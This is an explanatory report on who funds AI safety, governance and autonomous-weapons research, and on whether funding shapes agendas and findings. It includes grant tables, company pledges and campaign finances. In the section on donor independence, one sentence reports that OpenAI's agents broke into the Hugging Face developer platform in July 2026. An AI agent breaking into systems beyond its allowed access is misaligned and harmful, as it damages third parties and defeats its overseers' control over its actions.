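# Who funds AI safety experts, and whether funders shape research on autonomous weapons and AI governance

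## What the dispute is about and how money can shape research

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from AI systems, often catastrophic harm. AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that direct how people build and use AI, and the study of them. Philanthropies, AI companies and governments pay for this work, and defence ministries and contractors also pay for work that concerns weapons. Critics from opposing political camps say that funding determines which dangers researchers study. Funders and many researchers reply that the convictions came before the money.

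The experts discussed here do different jobs. Technical safety researchers run experiments on AI models and develop ways to keep them under human control. Outside evaluators test companies' models for dangerous abilities. Governance analysts write and assess proposals for rules, often at think tanks and universities. Arms-control specialists study limits on weapons, including autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

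Their funders differ as much. The main philanthropy is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Some donors who fund research on AI's dangers also made or invested in the technology, an overlap that Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes across the industry. AI companies employ safety staff, make grants and give in-kind (non-cash) support. METR, a non-profit evaluator, says it refuses money from AI companies, but according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, the companies give it substantial free use of their models for testing. Governments run their own grant programmes and institutes. A defence ministry that pays for a study of weapons policy will also be subject to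 that policy, so its money is stakeholder funding, meaning money from a body with a direct interest in the policy under study.

### Effective altruism and its test for causes

Much of the philanthropic money grew out of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or time. The movement's ideas go back to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save strangers far away. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* dates the first organisations to 2007, when Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to rate charities by their results, and to 2009, when two Oxford philosophers began asking people to pledge a tenth of their income against global poverty. Some members later turned to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent,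 drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Singer recounts in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that some of them held that losing all future generations would far outweigh any short-term concern.

Karnofsky also devised, around 2013, the test by which the movement compares causes. It has three parts. Importance is the size of the problem, tractability is how far extra effort would reduce it, and neglectedness is how little effort it receives already. *ITN framework*, a reference page from the movement's online forum, credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with a version from 2014 in which the three multiply together:

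good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The brackets are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. If two problems are equally important and tractable, but one receives $10 million a year and the other $1 billion (invented figures), an extra $1 million raises the smaller budget by 10% and the larger by 0.1%. The same gift therefore does a hundred times more good in the smaller field. By this reasoning, a donor that believed governments already gave autonomous weapons enough attention could rank them low without thinking them harmless.

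A donor who follows the test looks for fields that few others fund, and then provides most of their funding. If the donor in the example puts $50 million a year into the smaller problem, it pays for five-sixths of all the work there. Concentrated funding is therefore expected from a donor who applies the test honestly, and is not by itself evidence that the donor wants to control anyone.

The arithmetic still requires judgement. Open Philanthropy said it looked for causes that were strong on some combination of its criteria, and someone has to estimate how well a cause meets each one. There is little evidence for such estimates when the risk is extinction. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that extinction is by definition a unique event, so grantmakers get almost no feedback and rely on indirect indicators, which depend on a prior view of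 how AI will develop. A funder's worldview can therefore influence these estimates more than it can in malaria prevention, where funders can count deaths.

### Which harms count as AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish two conceptions of the field. The Safety Conception, which fits the plain meaning of "AI safety", includes a project if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI. They think many researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but they find that prominent people and organisations actually sort research by a narrower one. On this Catastrophic Conception, the field exclusively or mainly concerns catastrophes from future systems, so bias, toxic output, misinformation, breaches of privacy, and economic and environmental harm are either marginal or excluded.

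How a field is defined affects which projects its funders consider and whom politicians invite as its experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give an example in which two teams run similar experiments on a present-day model, but only one adds the premise that its result will carry over to more powerful systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, that premise makes the team's paper safety research, though it has nothing to do with the quality of the experiment. The people most likely to include it are those who already accept the Catastrophic Conception. The definition therefore helps determine who can earn a living as a safety expert before any grantmaker reads an application. The two philosophers want safety funders to be open to work that doesn't mention catastrophe.

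Their evidence is quoted definitions and mission statements, which show that the narrow usage is common but not how much money goes to research defined that way. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed papers, found research on a wide range of risks and concluded that the field is much broader than its association with existential risk suggests. Both could be right, because Campos and Schiff note that philanthropists in this area built forums for sharing research without formal peer review, and a review of journals and conferences would miss that work.

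Autonomous weapons can fall under AI safety or under AI ethics, the neighbouring community best known for work on fairness, transparency and accountability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list state warfare among the catastrophic harms, while Campos and Schiff name autonomous weapons among the concerns that drove AI ethics until about 2020. A funder of "AI safety" can therefore leave weapons out without having taken a view on them.

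### Routes from money to research

Funders shape research most directly by choosing people. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* says that it hires a leader for each new fund and will delay entering some areas if it cannot find the right person. Its staff also recruit, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes headhunting as taking far more staff time per dollar than other parts of the job. The choice of people matters more in a new field, because funders making the first grants had no degrees or established careers to go by.

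Funders also choose topics by publishing lists of the work they want. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving asks for people to start work on policy in neglected countries, better specifications of how models should behave, and information security. It says it receives no promising applications for most of the activities it would like to support. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) observes that earlier programmes, including ones from OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, mainly targeted technical work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The paper uses this observation to argue for more funding for research with human participants.

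Researchers can censor themselves without being told to, keeping quiet because they suspect a finding or public remark would endanger their next grant. Self-censorship rarely leaves a record, which makes it easy to allege and hard to rule out.

Dependence on access can shape research even where no money changes hands. An evaluator cannot test a model that the company will not share, and a weapons analyst may need performance data that only a ministry holds. Either may soften a report to keep that access. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes monitoring AI companies from outside, argues that philanthropic money partly solves this problem because a monitor with its own income does not rely on the companies for its survival. It also warns that the monitor then answers to its donors' priorities and worldviews, and that donors can withdraw faster than governments change.

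The last mechanism is crowding out, in which attention or money for one subject leaves less for another. The scarce resource may be grants, talented graduates or legislators' time.

### Selection, influence and a hypothetical example

Through these routes, a funder can affect which questions researchers study (an agenda effect) or which answers they report (a findings effect). An agenda effect can make a body of work lopsided in what it covers even if every paper is honest.

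Funders can produce either effect through selection or influence. Selection means funding people who already hold a view or interest, which changes the overall output without changing anyone's mind. Influence means that funded people change their topics, conclusions or public statements because of the funder.

Suppose 50 researchers want to study autonomous weapons and another 50 want to study loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction. A funder has 50 posts and hires only the second group. All the funded work is now on loss of control, although half the researchers wanted to study something else and nobody changed their views. This is an agenda effect by selection, and it is as large as such an effect can be. If interviewed, the 50 funded researchers would truthfully say that nobody told them what to think.

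Suppose instead that the funder hires 25 researchers from each group and makes it known that it will renew only the posts on loss of control. The 25 weapons researchers switch, so the funder again supports 50 people working on loss of control. A count of papers would not distinguish the two cases, though in the second case half the researchers changed topic to keep their funding.

Funders can also tilt findings by choosing whom to hire. If 25 researchers on loss of control of AI think disaster is likely and 25 think it is unlikely, a funder with 25 posts can hire only the worried ones, and all of them will sincerely report danger.

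If nobody was paying the weapons researchers in the original case before the funder arrived, weapons research had no funded posts then and has none now. Its share of the total is zero, but the funder took nothing from it. Crowding out would occur if, for example, a university that would have created ten weapons posts followed the fashion instead, or ten weapons researchers retrained because the jobs were in another field. To show crowding out, one must estimate what would have happened without the funder, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about that. Campos and Schiff give a real example, Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Some in the AI safety community say the grant sped up a dangerous race, while others say OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over safety.

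### Four positions

People in this dispute hold four main positions, and more than one can be true. For example, a funder may be entirely sincere and still leave a related subject short of money.

Critics of existential-risk philanthropy say that it displaces work on present harms and on weapons. In the strongest version of their argument, a few unelected donors decided that one family of risks mattered most, then paid for the courses, fellowships and institutes that turn newcomers into AI safety experts. Legislators who ask for expert advice therefore hear the donors' priorities. The critics add that no donor of that size supports people whom an algorithm wrongly refuses a benefit or whom an autonomous weapon may target. Campos and Schiff, who are not hostile to the sector, write that sustained funding let Open Philanthropy "express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous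 channels". Evidence for displacement would be that posts and grants for present harms or weapons shrank, or grew more slowly than in comparable fields, where existential-risk money arrived, especially if researchers who left that work named the money as their reason. Growth in both kinds of work together would be evidence against it. A rising share of funding for existential risk would be weak evidence, since new money can raise that share without reducing the funding for other work.

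A second camp holds that company money turns safety work to commercial ends. Some in this camp say that companies talk about distant catastrophes to look responsible while resisting rules that would bind them today, a risk that Harding and Kirk-Giannini also see in the narrow definition. Others say that companies want rules because rules hurt their smaller rivals. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", made that charge in October 2025 against Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He wrote in a post that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a firm bends public rules to its own advantage. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark,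 the target of the post, called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

Albergotti (2025), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, sided with Clark about motive. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, he judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "aren't faking it" and that the quarrel reflects a real philosophical divide about the technology. He presented this as his own assessment after years of weighing corporate claims, not as a documented fact. His column also includes a sharper objection from the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincere but says the company still profits from the safety framing. If Shapira is right, proving that they are sincere does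 not answer the charge.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, gives another argument against the capture theory. He writes that AI companies discourage their current staff from speaking about existential risk, and that a company that wanted to spread fear would hardly do that. The argument is strong against a crude version of the theory but weaker against a subtle one, because a company with a careful message for regulators would also want its staff to keep to that message. The discouragement he describes would itself be an example of an employer causing self-censorship.

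The research that companies fund would provide better evidence. The commercial reading would be weaker if company-paid researchers reported results that hurt their sponsor as often as independent researchers studying the same questions did, and stronger if unwelcome results appeared only after researchers left the company. Testing Sacks's version requires examining who bears the cost of the rules that Anthropic supports. Rules that bind Anthropic but exempt small firms would be poorly suited to crushing startups.

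On weapons, the charge is that defence money narrows the debate. Those who make it can argue that a defence ministry buys the weapon, controls the data and pays the expert, so an analyst who needs a contract or a security clearance will study how to make an autonomous weapon reliable, or how a commander should supervise it, and will seldom ask whether anyone should build it. The option of a ban could then disappear from the debate even if every paper were accurate. People in defence have also joined the wider dispute. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, reports that official accounts of the US Defense Department posted a slogan setting "Americanism" against effective altruism, and that the chief technology officer of Palantir, a defence contractor, likened the movement to Marxism. These attacks on a rival source of ideas do not show that defence money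 changed anyone's research. The charge would have support if experts with similar training raised the question of prohibition less often after taking defence money. The case for influence would weaken if defence-funded authors backed binding limits about as often as their peers, or if the difference existed before their first contract, though funders could still be selecting experts whose views suited them.

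The funders say they followed sincere convictions and filled a gap that others had left. Tuna told Forbes India, in *Change agents*, that hundreds of billions of dollars go into making AI more capable, that competition pushes every company forward, and that managing the risks takes coordination that the market does not supply. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) still called efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded". Defenders of effective altruism also deny that the movement exists to produce fear of AI. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has for years received much more money than AI. This answers the claim that the donors care only about AI, but not the question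 of how they divide the money they spend on it.

The order of events gives this position some support. According to Campos and Schiff, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first bodies to work on extinction from AI, turned to the subject in 2005. That was about six years before effective altruism had a name and about a decade before Open Philanthropy's AI programme, so the founders' conviction came before that particular money. Many other people entered the field after the grants began, and judging their cases would require dated evidence of what each person believed and worked on before the first payment. The funders' case would be stronger if researchers kept to their topic when a grant ended. It would be weaker if applicants changed subject soon after a funder announced its priorities, or if other payers had been willing to fund the work all along. Even a dated change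 of mind would need careful interpretation, because people also change their minds when they hear a good argument, and they may have heard it at a conference the funder paid for.

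## Who pays for AI safety and governance research

Research on catastrophic risks from AI started with very little money. According to Campos and Schiff, a small group of private donors supported the field in its first years. The investor Peter Thiel was the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became that company's first investor. Thiel was therefore funding both AI development and research on its dangers before the field had a large funder.

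Funding grew from 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit focused on the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set up its AI risk programme in 2016 under Holden Karnofsky and quickly became the main grantmaker. By 2023 it had granted about $330 million for training, conferences, fellowships, academic research and new organisations. Most early work in the field was technical. After ChatGPT drew wide public attention to AI in late 2022, Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants for policy and governance.

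### The main grantmakers in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient gave more in 2025 than in all the years up to 2023. The 2025 figure comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which estimates what each of the field's main grantmakers gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. Manifund, a platform for small grants, includes itself in the list. The table below uses the bulletin's 1 November 2026 edition. A dash means Manifund gives no figure.

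| Funder | Main source of the money | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit that also invests | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | – | 100 |
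| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient and others | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | The German investor Jan Beckers | – | 10 |
| Manifund | Donors who use its platform | 6 | 8 |
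| Transformative AI Fund | Donations to an effective altruism fund | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |
| **Coefficient's share** | | **72%** | **54%** |

Coefficient's share is its giving divided by the total: 409 ÷ 566 for 2025 and 1,000 ÷ 1,852 for 2026. Coefficient expects to more than double its giving, but its share falls because the other funders together expect to increase theirs from $157 million to $852 million. Their growth is much less certain than the 2025 figures. Without the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million, for instance, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 62%.

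Both of Coefficient's figures include some money that may not be for AI. Manifund reached $409 million by adding $324 million in grants from a fund for AI to $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Without the second fund, Coefficient's share for 2025 is 67%. The $1 billion for 2026 is less precise. In a job advertisement, Coefficient Giving says its catastrophic risks division expects to direct around $1 billion that year to AI and biosecurity combined. If a quarter of that went to biosecurity (an invented proportion), Coefficient's share would drop to 47%.

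The rows also overlap. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot, which trains newcomers and makes small grants, so some of the same dollars can appear twice. Two apparent alternatives to Moskovitz's money rely partly on him. The Survival and Flourishing Fund once depended on a single donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but Moskovitz is supplying $29 million of the $63 million in its main 2026 round. He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding these two sums to Coefficient's billion raises the share for 2026 only from 54% to about 56%.

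Manifund found that Coefficient's public database omits three grants: $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit that studies how to align AI with human interests; more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a safety research group; and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The database showed $287 million for 2026 by November, and these grants would bring that to about $527 million. Observer describes the Resolution grant as a commitment of up to $160 million, which is slightly more than all the other listed funders gave in 2025.

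Longview discloses even less. It sends its Frontier AI Fund reports to donors but does not publish them. Longview says this lets the fund support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects" (*Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*). Its expected figure of $200 million for 2026 comes from a recruitment page that it has since taken down. Manifund had to estimate the Tactical Opportunities Fund's totals because that fund publishes no yearly figures.

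Most of these doubts have little effect on the 2025 result. Coefficient provided about two-thirds to three-quarters of the money under any reasonable treatment of the listed funders. The range for 2026 is much wider, and any single percentage for that year depends on several promises.

### Companies, governments and work on present harms

The table covers grantmakers, so it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety staff. That spending could be large. For example, if the companies together employed 500 safety researchers at $1 million each per year (invented figures), they would spend $500 million a year, more than Coefficient gave in 2025. Coefficient's share is therefore a share of outside grants, not of all funding for AI safety experts.

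The companies' grants to outsiders have been much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. Manifund reports that the fund distributed most of this in 2024 and 2025, named no new grantees in 2026 and seems to be winding down. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, announced a $5 million fund in September 2026. In October the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years. That averages $50 million a year, more than most funders in the table expect to give, but the valuation is Nvidia's own and researchers cannot use computing power to pay salaries.

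Governments also pay, often jointly with companies. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropies. In the United States, DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, runs a programme called AI Forge with the National Science Foundation. It offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems. A researcher with money from the Alignment Project could truthfully describe it as a government grant, although AI companies paid for some of it. (Defence ministries, which pay for much of the research on weapons, do not appear in Manifund's table at all.)

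Another set of foundations pays for work on harms that AI already causes. In 2017 the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave $10 million to help launch the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, alongside the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and several foundations. According to Observer, the fund supported research on bias, accountability and the development of AI in the public interest. Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations, is a more recent funder of such work. Manifund's table lists neither because Manifund meant to help people seeking money for AI safety in the narrower sense, so the table cannot show whether existential-risk philanthropy has displaced work on present harms.

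The OpenAI Foundation funds both AI safety and work that few people would call safety research. Its "AI resilience" programme covers model safety, biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits that provide community services, arts and local journalism. The recipients can choose any AI tools they like, or none.

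### How FAR.AI combines its payers

FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems for weaknesses and runs workshops for safety researchers, combines these sources of money. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it said it had secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 and named five main supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a think tank at Georgetown University) and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. It planned to double its research staff from 15 to more than 30 and start a technical governance team. FAR.AI presents its range of funders as a protection for its independence.

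Open Philanthropy may have supplied most of FAR.AI's reported total. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, a third-party copy of Open Philanthropy's grant record, lists a three-year grant of $28,675,000, dated September 2025. If FAR.AI counted the whole grant in its total of "over $30 million", Open Philanthropy supplied up to 96% of the money. If the total was $35 million, for example, the share would still be 82%. In either case, the other four funders would have given a few million dollars between them at most.

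FAR.AI could not easily replace Coefficient as a funder, but that doesn't show that Coefficient directs its research. According to the grant record, the money supports an expansion of the technical team, a governance team and a fellowship programme. A three-year grant also gives researchers more freedom than one that needs renewing every few months. To judge how independent an organisation is, readers need to know the amounts and end dates of its grants, which a list of funders' logos doesn't include.

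### Money promised by OpenAI and Anthropic

Much of the growth that funders expect depends on the value of two companies. OpenAI started as a non-profit, and its foundation still controls the business. The foundation owns about 26% of the company, a stake worth around $130 billion after the reorganisation in October 2025. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the foundation promised $25 billion in October 2025 for health and for managing the effects of AI, with no deadline. In March 2026 the foundation promised to grant $1 billion over the following year.

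Before then, the non-profit's grants were modest, totaling $7.6 million in 2024. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) identifies two safety grants within that sum: $1 million for the fund that the Frontier Model Forum had set up and $950,000 for the University of California, Berkeley.

By late September 2026 the foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press coverage that Manifund cites. In June it had said it was finalising more than $130 million for AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of recipients. The table's $250 million is Manifund's guess at the final figure. The same foundation can therefore be described as a $25 billion, $1 billion, $815 million or $200 million funder, but only the last figure is money it has paid out.

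Anthropic's money is at an earlier stage. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated that, at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, each pledge would be worth roughly $5.4 billion and all seven about $37.8 billion, based on Forbes' estimate that each co-founder held about 1.8% of the shares. The total is nearly ten times what Coefficient had given to all causes in its history. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.) Employees can also pledge shares, which Anthropic matches with its own, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that about half of them do.

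In October 2026 the company added a plan for an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders agree (Sultan and Shah, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*). The board could add another 2% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a starting level. Anthropic has not disclosed that level, but if it were $2 trillion, a rise to $3 trillion would allow, but not require, the board to increase the fund's stake from 5% to 7%. Anthropic says the fund's shares will not be used for lobbying or political donations.

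The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy* estimates that 5% of Anthropic's shares could be worth $75 billion to $100 billion, based on a stock market valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will go to public purposes, including the founders' and employees' pledges. At the same valuations, those shares would be worth $300 billion to $400 billion. If 1% of the lower figure went to AI safety, it would exceed five years of grants at the 2025 rate.

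Safety researchers may not get any of this money. Under the plan, the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not an independent charity. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that Anthropic has yet to say who will govern the fund, who may receive money or when payments will start. Anthropic has suggested donations to non-profits, direct payments to groups of people and help for workers whom AI displaces. The founders and employees can give to whatever causes they choose. Until they sell shares and make grants, the pledges are evidence of what they intend and don't belong in a table of research funding.

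### Whether more donors means more independent judgement

New donors could make the field less dependent on Coefficient, but only if they reach their own conclusions. Suppose each of five funders has a 20% chance of accepting an unusual but sound proposal. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five follow the same advisers and always agree, the chance is 20%, the same as with one funder.

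The larger funders seem to draw on the same small group of people. The OpenAI Foundation hired its head of life sciences from Coefficient, and in July 2026 the leader of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme also left to join the foundation. The founder of the Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on the advisory board for Schmidt's AI safety work. In September Coefficient handed its career-change programme to BlueDot, with a grant to run it. Such connections are normal in a small profession and do not prove that the funders think alike. But when one funder turns down a researcher, the next may consult some of the same people.

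Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Her first example is Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the AI developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and still funds it, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their stock market listings. Stan points out that this figure is a projection from a model, which she could not check, and that it covers giving to every cause.

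Part of her argument is that a fall in AI shares would reduce the money for outside scrutiny, perhaps just when a failing company was tempted to cut corners. This is very plausible. The field lost a large donor when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Charities lost grants they had counted on from its Future Fund, and Transformer notes that some grants faced clawback, meaning that recipients had to return the money. Gifts from legitimately earned Anthropic shares should not carry the risk of clawback.

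It is harder to say whether donors would be lenient towards the companies that made them rich. Someone who plans to give away 80% of their shares loses little personal comfort when the price falls, but they have less to give, so even an entirely generous donor has a reason to dislike research that damages the company. Transformer quotes a prediction from the effective altruism movement's forum that donors inside the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". It also predicts that groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, will receive little of the Anthropic money. The grants themselves will be much better evidence than these forecasts, especially any grants to organisations whose proposals would reduce Anthropic's revenue.

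Anthropic's rules for managing risk recommend that AI companies commission independent bodies to review their safety claims, and require that those reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the drafting of the latest version of the rules, has written that Anthropic employees could be a major source of donations for such reviewers. A non-profit reviewer could therefore own no Anthropic shares and still rely on donations from people who do.

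Some funders have taken steps to limit financial conflicts of interest. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, and says that none of its donors dominates. Coefficient has said that it will by default give away any shares it acquires by investing in AI and biosecurity companies. It says this is to keep its policy grants independent of any financial interest in companies that policy would affect. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes the commitment from the recipient's side. Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, worth about $500 million in November 2025, went into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year, according to Forbes India. These steps reduce what a funder stands to gain from a company's success, but they do not change the funder's beliefs about AI, which may matter more for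 the choice of research topics.

Some technology fortunes, including Tallinn's, fund work that isn't industry-friendly. His stated priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Twelve part-time recommenders worked on the fund's 2026 grants in three separate tracks, and around 40 other people each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give out in faster grants. With 40 people controlling their own budgets, one donor may make more varied grants than ten donors who all ask the same adviser.

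Donors can also look alike because they have few different organisations to fund. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that this happens in political advocacy in Washington, where he counts only a handful of established AI safety groups, with similar tactics. Newly rich employees may hold a wide range of views, but he expects them to find few organisations that represent those views and to give to the existing ones or not at all. As an example, he cites a bill that combined federal safety rules with limits on state AI laws. Leading safety groups campaigned against it, but he thinks a different safety coalition might have bargained over it. Leicht admits that he liked the bill, so his view of the groups is not neutral, but his argument about donors does not depend on the bill's merits. It could also apply to research institutes, since donors cannot fund work that no organisation is set up to do.

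*Signals in the Noise* calls sustained funding from outside the industry the most valuable structural step for independent monitoring of AI systems. Such funding is difficult to secure because the largest new sums come from the industry or from people who got rich in it. A monitoring organization that wanted to avoid that money would have to turn to governments, older foundations or funds with rules like those of Astralis.

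### Accountability and the case for more funders

Donors with no connection to an AI company still face the objection that nobody elected them. Observer describes technology founders who are "not waiting for governments" to decide how society should manage AI's risks and rewards. Campos and Schiff call AI risk work an "elite‑led project", unlike mass movements such as environmentalism, and report a criticism that the field is close to a monoculture. Voters and legislators can complain if a government agency ignores an important danger, and eventually replace its leaders, but a researcher whose topic a foundation ignores can only look for another foundation.

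The way funders find projects partly supports this objection. Only six of the 13 funders in Manifund's table take general applications, and those six account for $142 million of the $1,852 million expected in 2026, or about 8%. The field is more open than that share suggests, because Coefficient invites proposals on chosen subjects and one of its teams takes a general application. Still, most of the money goes to work that a funder has requested or sought out. Coefficient has 43 grantmaking staff on teams devoted to AI. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, told applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million.

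Funders can also withdraw support because of what a recipient says in public. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund cancelled the rest of a grant recommendation to one researcher, saying it found some of his public statements objectionable and contrary to its values. The body that organises the fund's grants also says it will not recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. A funder may have good reasons for such a rule, and the cancellation did not involve a research finding, but the case gives other applicants a reason to be careful about what they say in public.

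Defenders of the philanthropies can reply that private foundations have always chosen their own causes, which lets them support work before it has political backing. Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, years before most legislators took an interest. Publicly funded research can also have company backers, as the British Alignment Project does.

Coefficient also says that it doesn't want to be the only large funder. It told Transformer that it increasingly works with donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna and wants to move "more philanthropic money off the sidelines". It has raised more than $300 million from others in recent years, though for global health. It changed its name partly to separate itself from the couple's foundation. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient names staff time as the main limit on its work. By this account, funding is concentrated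 because other donors are absent.

The offer appears sincere from the available evidence, but much depends on how new donors accept it. Coefficient now runs funds for particular causes, open to anyone who gives at least $250,000 a year. These donors add money, but Coefficient's staff still research and select the grants, so its share of the field's money might even rise. Donors would spread decision-making more widely if they hired their own grantmakers or divided their budget among people with different views. However, they would need experienced staff, and Coefficient itself cannot find enough in this field.

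## Who pays for research on autonomous weapons

Most funders of work on autonomous weapons are outside AI safety philanthropy. Private foundations fund the campaigners who want a treaty. States fund the institutes that advise disarmament diplomats, while defence ministries and arms companies fund many of the think tanks that write about military AI. AI safety philanthropy adds some grants and one large organisation, the Future of Life Institute. Most of these bodies publish their total income but not how much they spend on weapons work, so one with a large budget may have only a small weapons programme.

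### The campaign for a treaty

Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 as a coalition of non-governmental organisations that want a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. By the end of 2025 it had 301 member organisations in 76 countries, and Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch sat on its steering committee.

Foundations provided 97% of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' revenue in the year to March 2021, according to its *Annual Report 2020* (2022). Governments provided nothing that year and about 0.5% the year before.

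Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) states that most funding from April 2024 to March 2025 came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva. The foundation passed the money to Mines Action Canada, a coalition member that managed the campaign's finances at the time. A private Japanese donor, United Peace International, also paid for outreach and advocacy. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) names the same two sources for the previous year. Neither report identifies any donors behind the Swiss foundation, so readers cannot tell whether the money came from a technology fortune, for example.

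The sums are small. Stop Killer Robots took over its own finances in August 2025, and by the end of December it had received CHF 720,939 in donations and CHF 477,813 in grants, about CHF 1.2 million in all. It spent about CHF 481,000 in those five months, 23% of it on media and communications and 11% on research and monitoring. The accounts list staff pay separately, so the real share for research could be higher. Five months of income is a poor guide to a full year, because donors may have paid some of it in advance.

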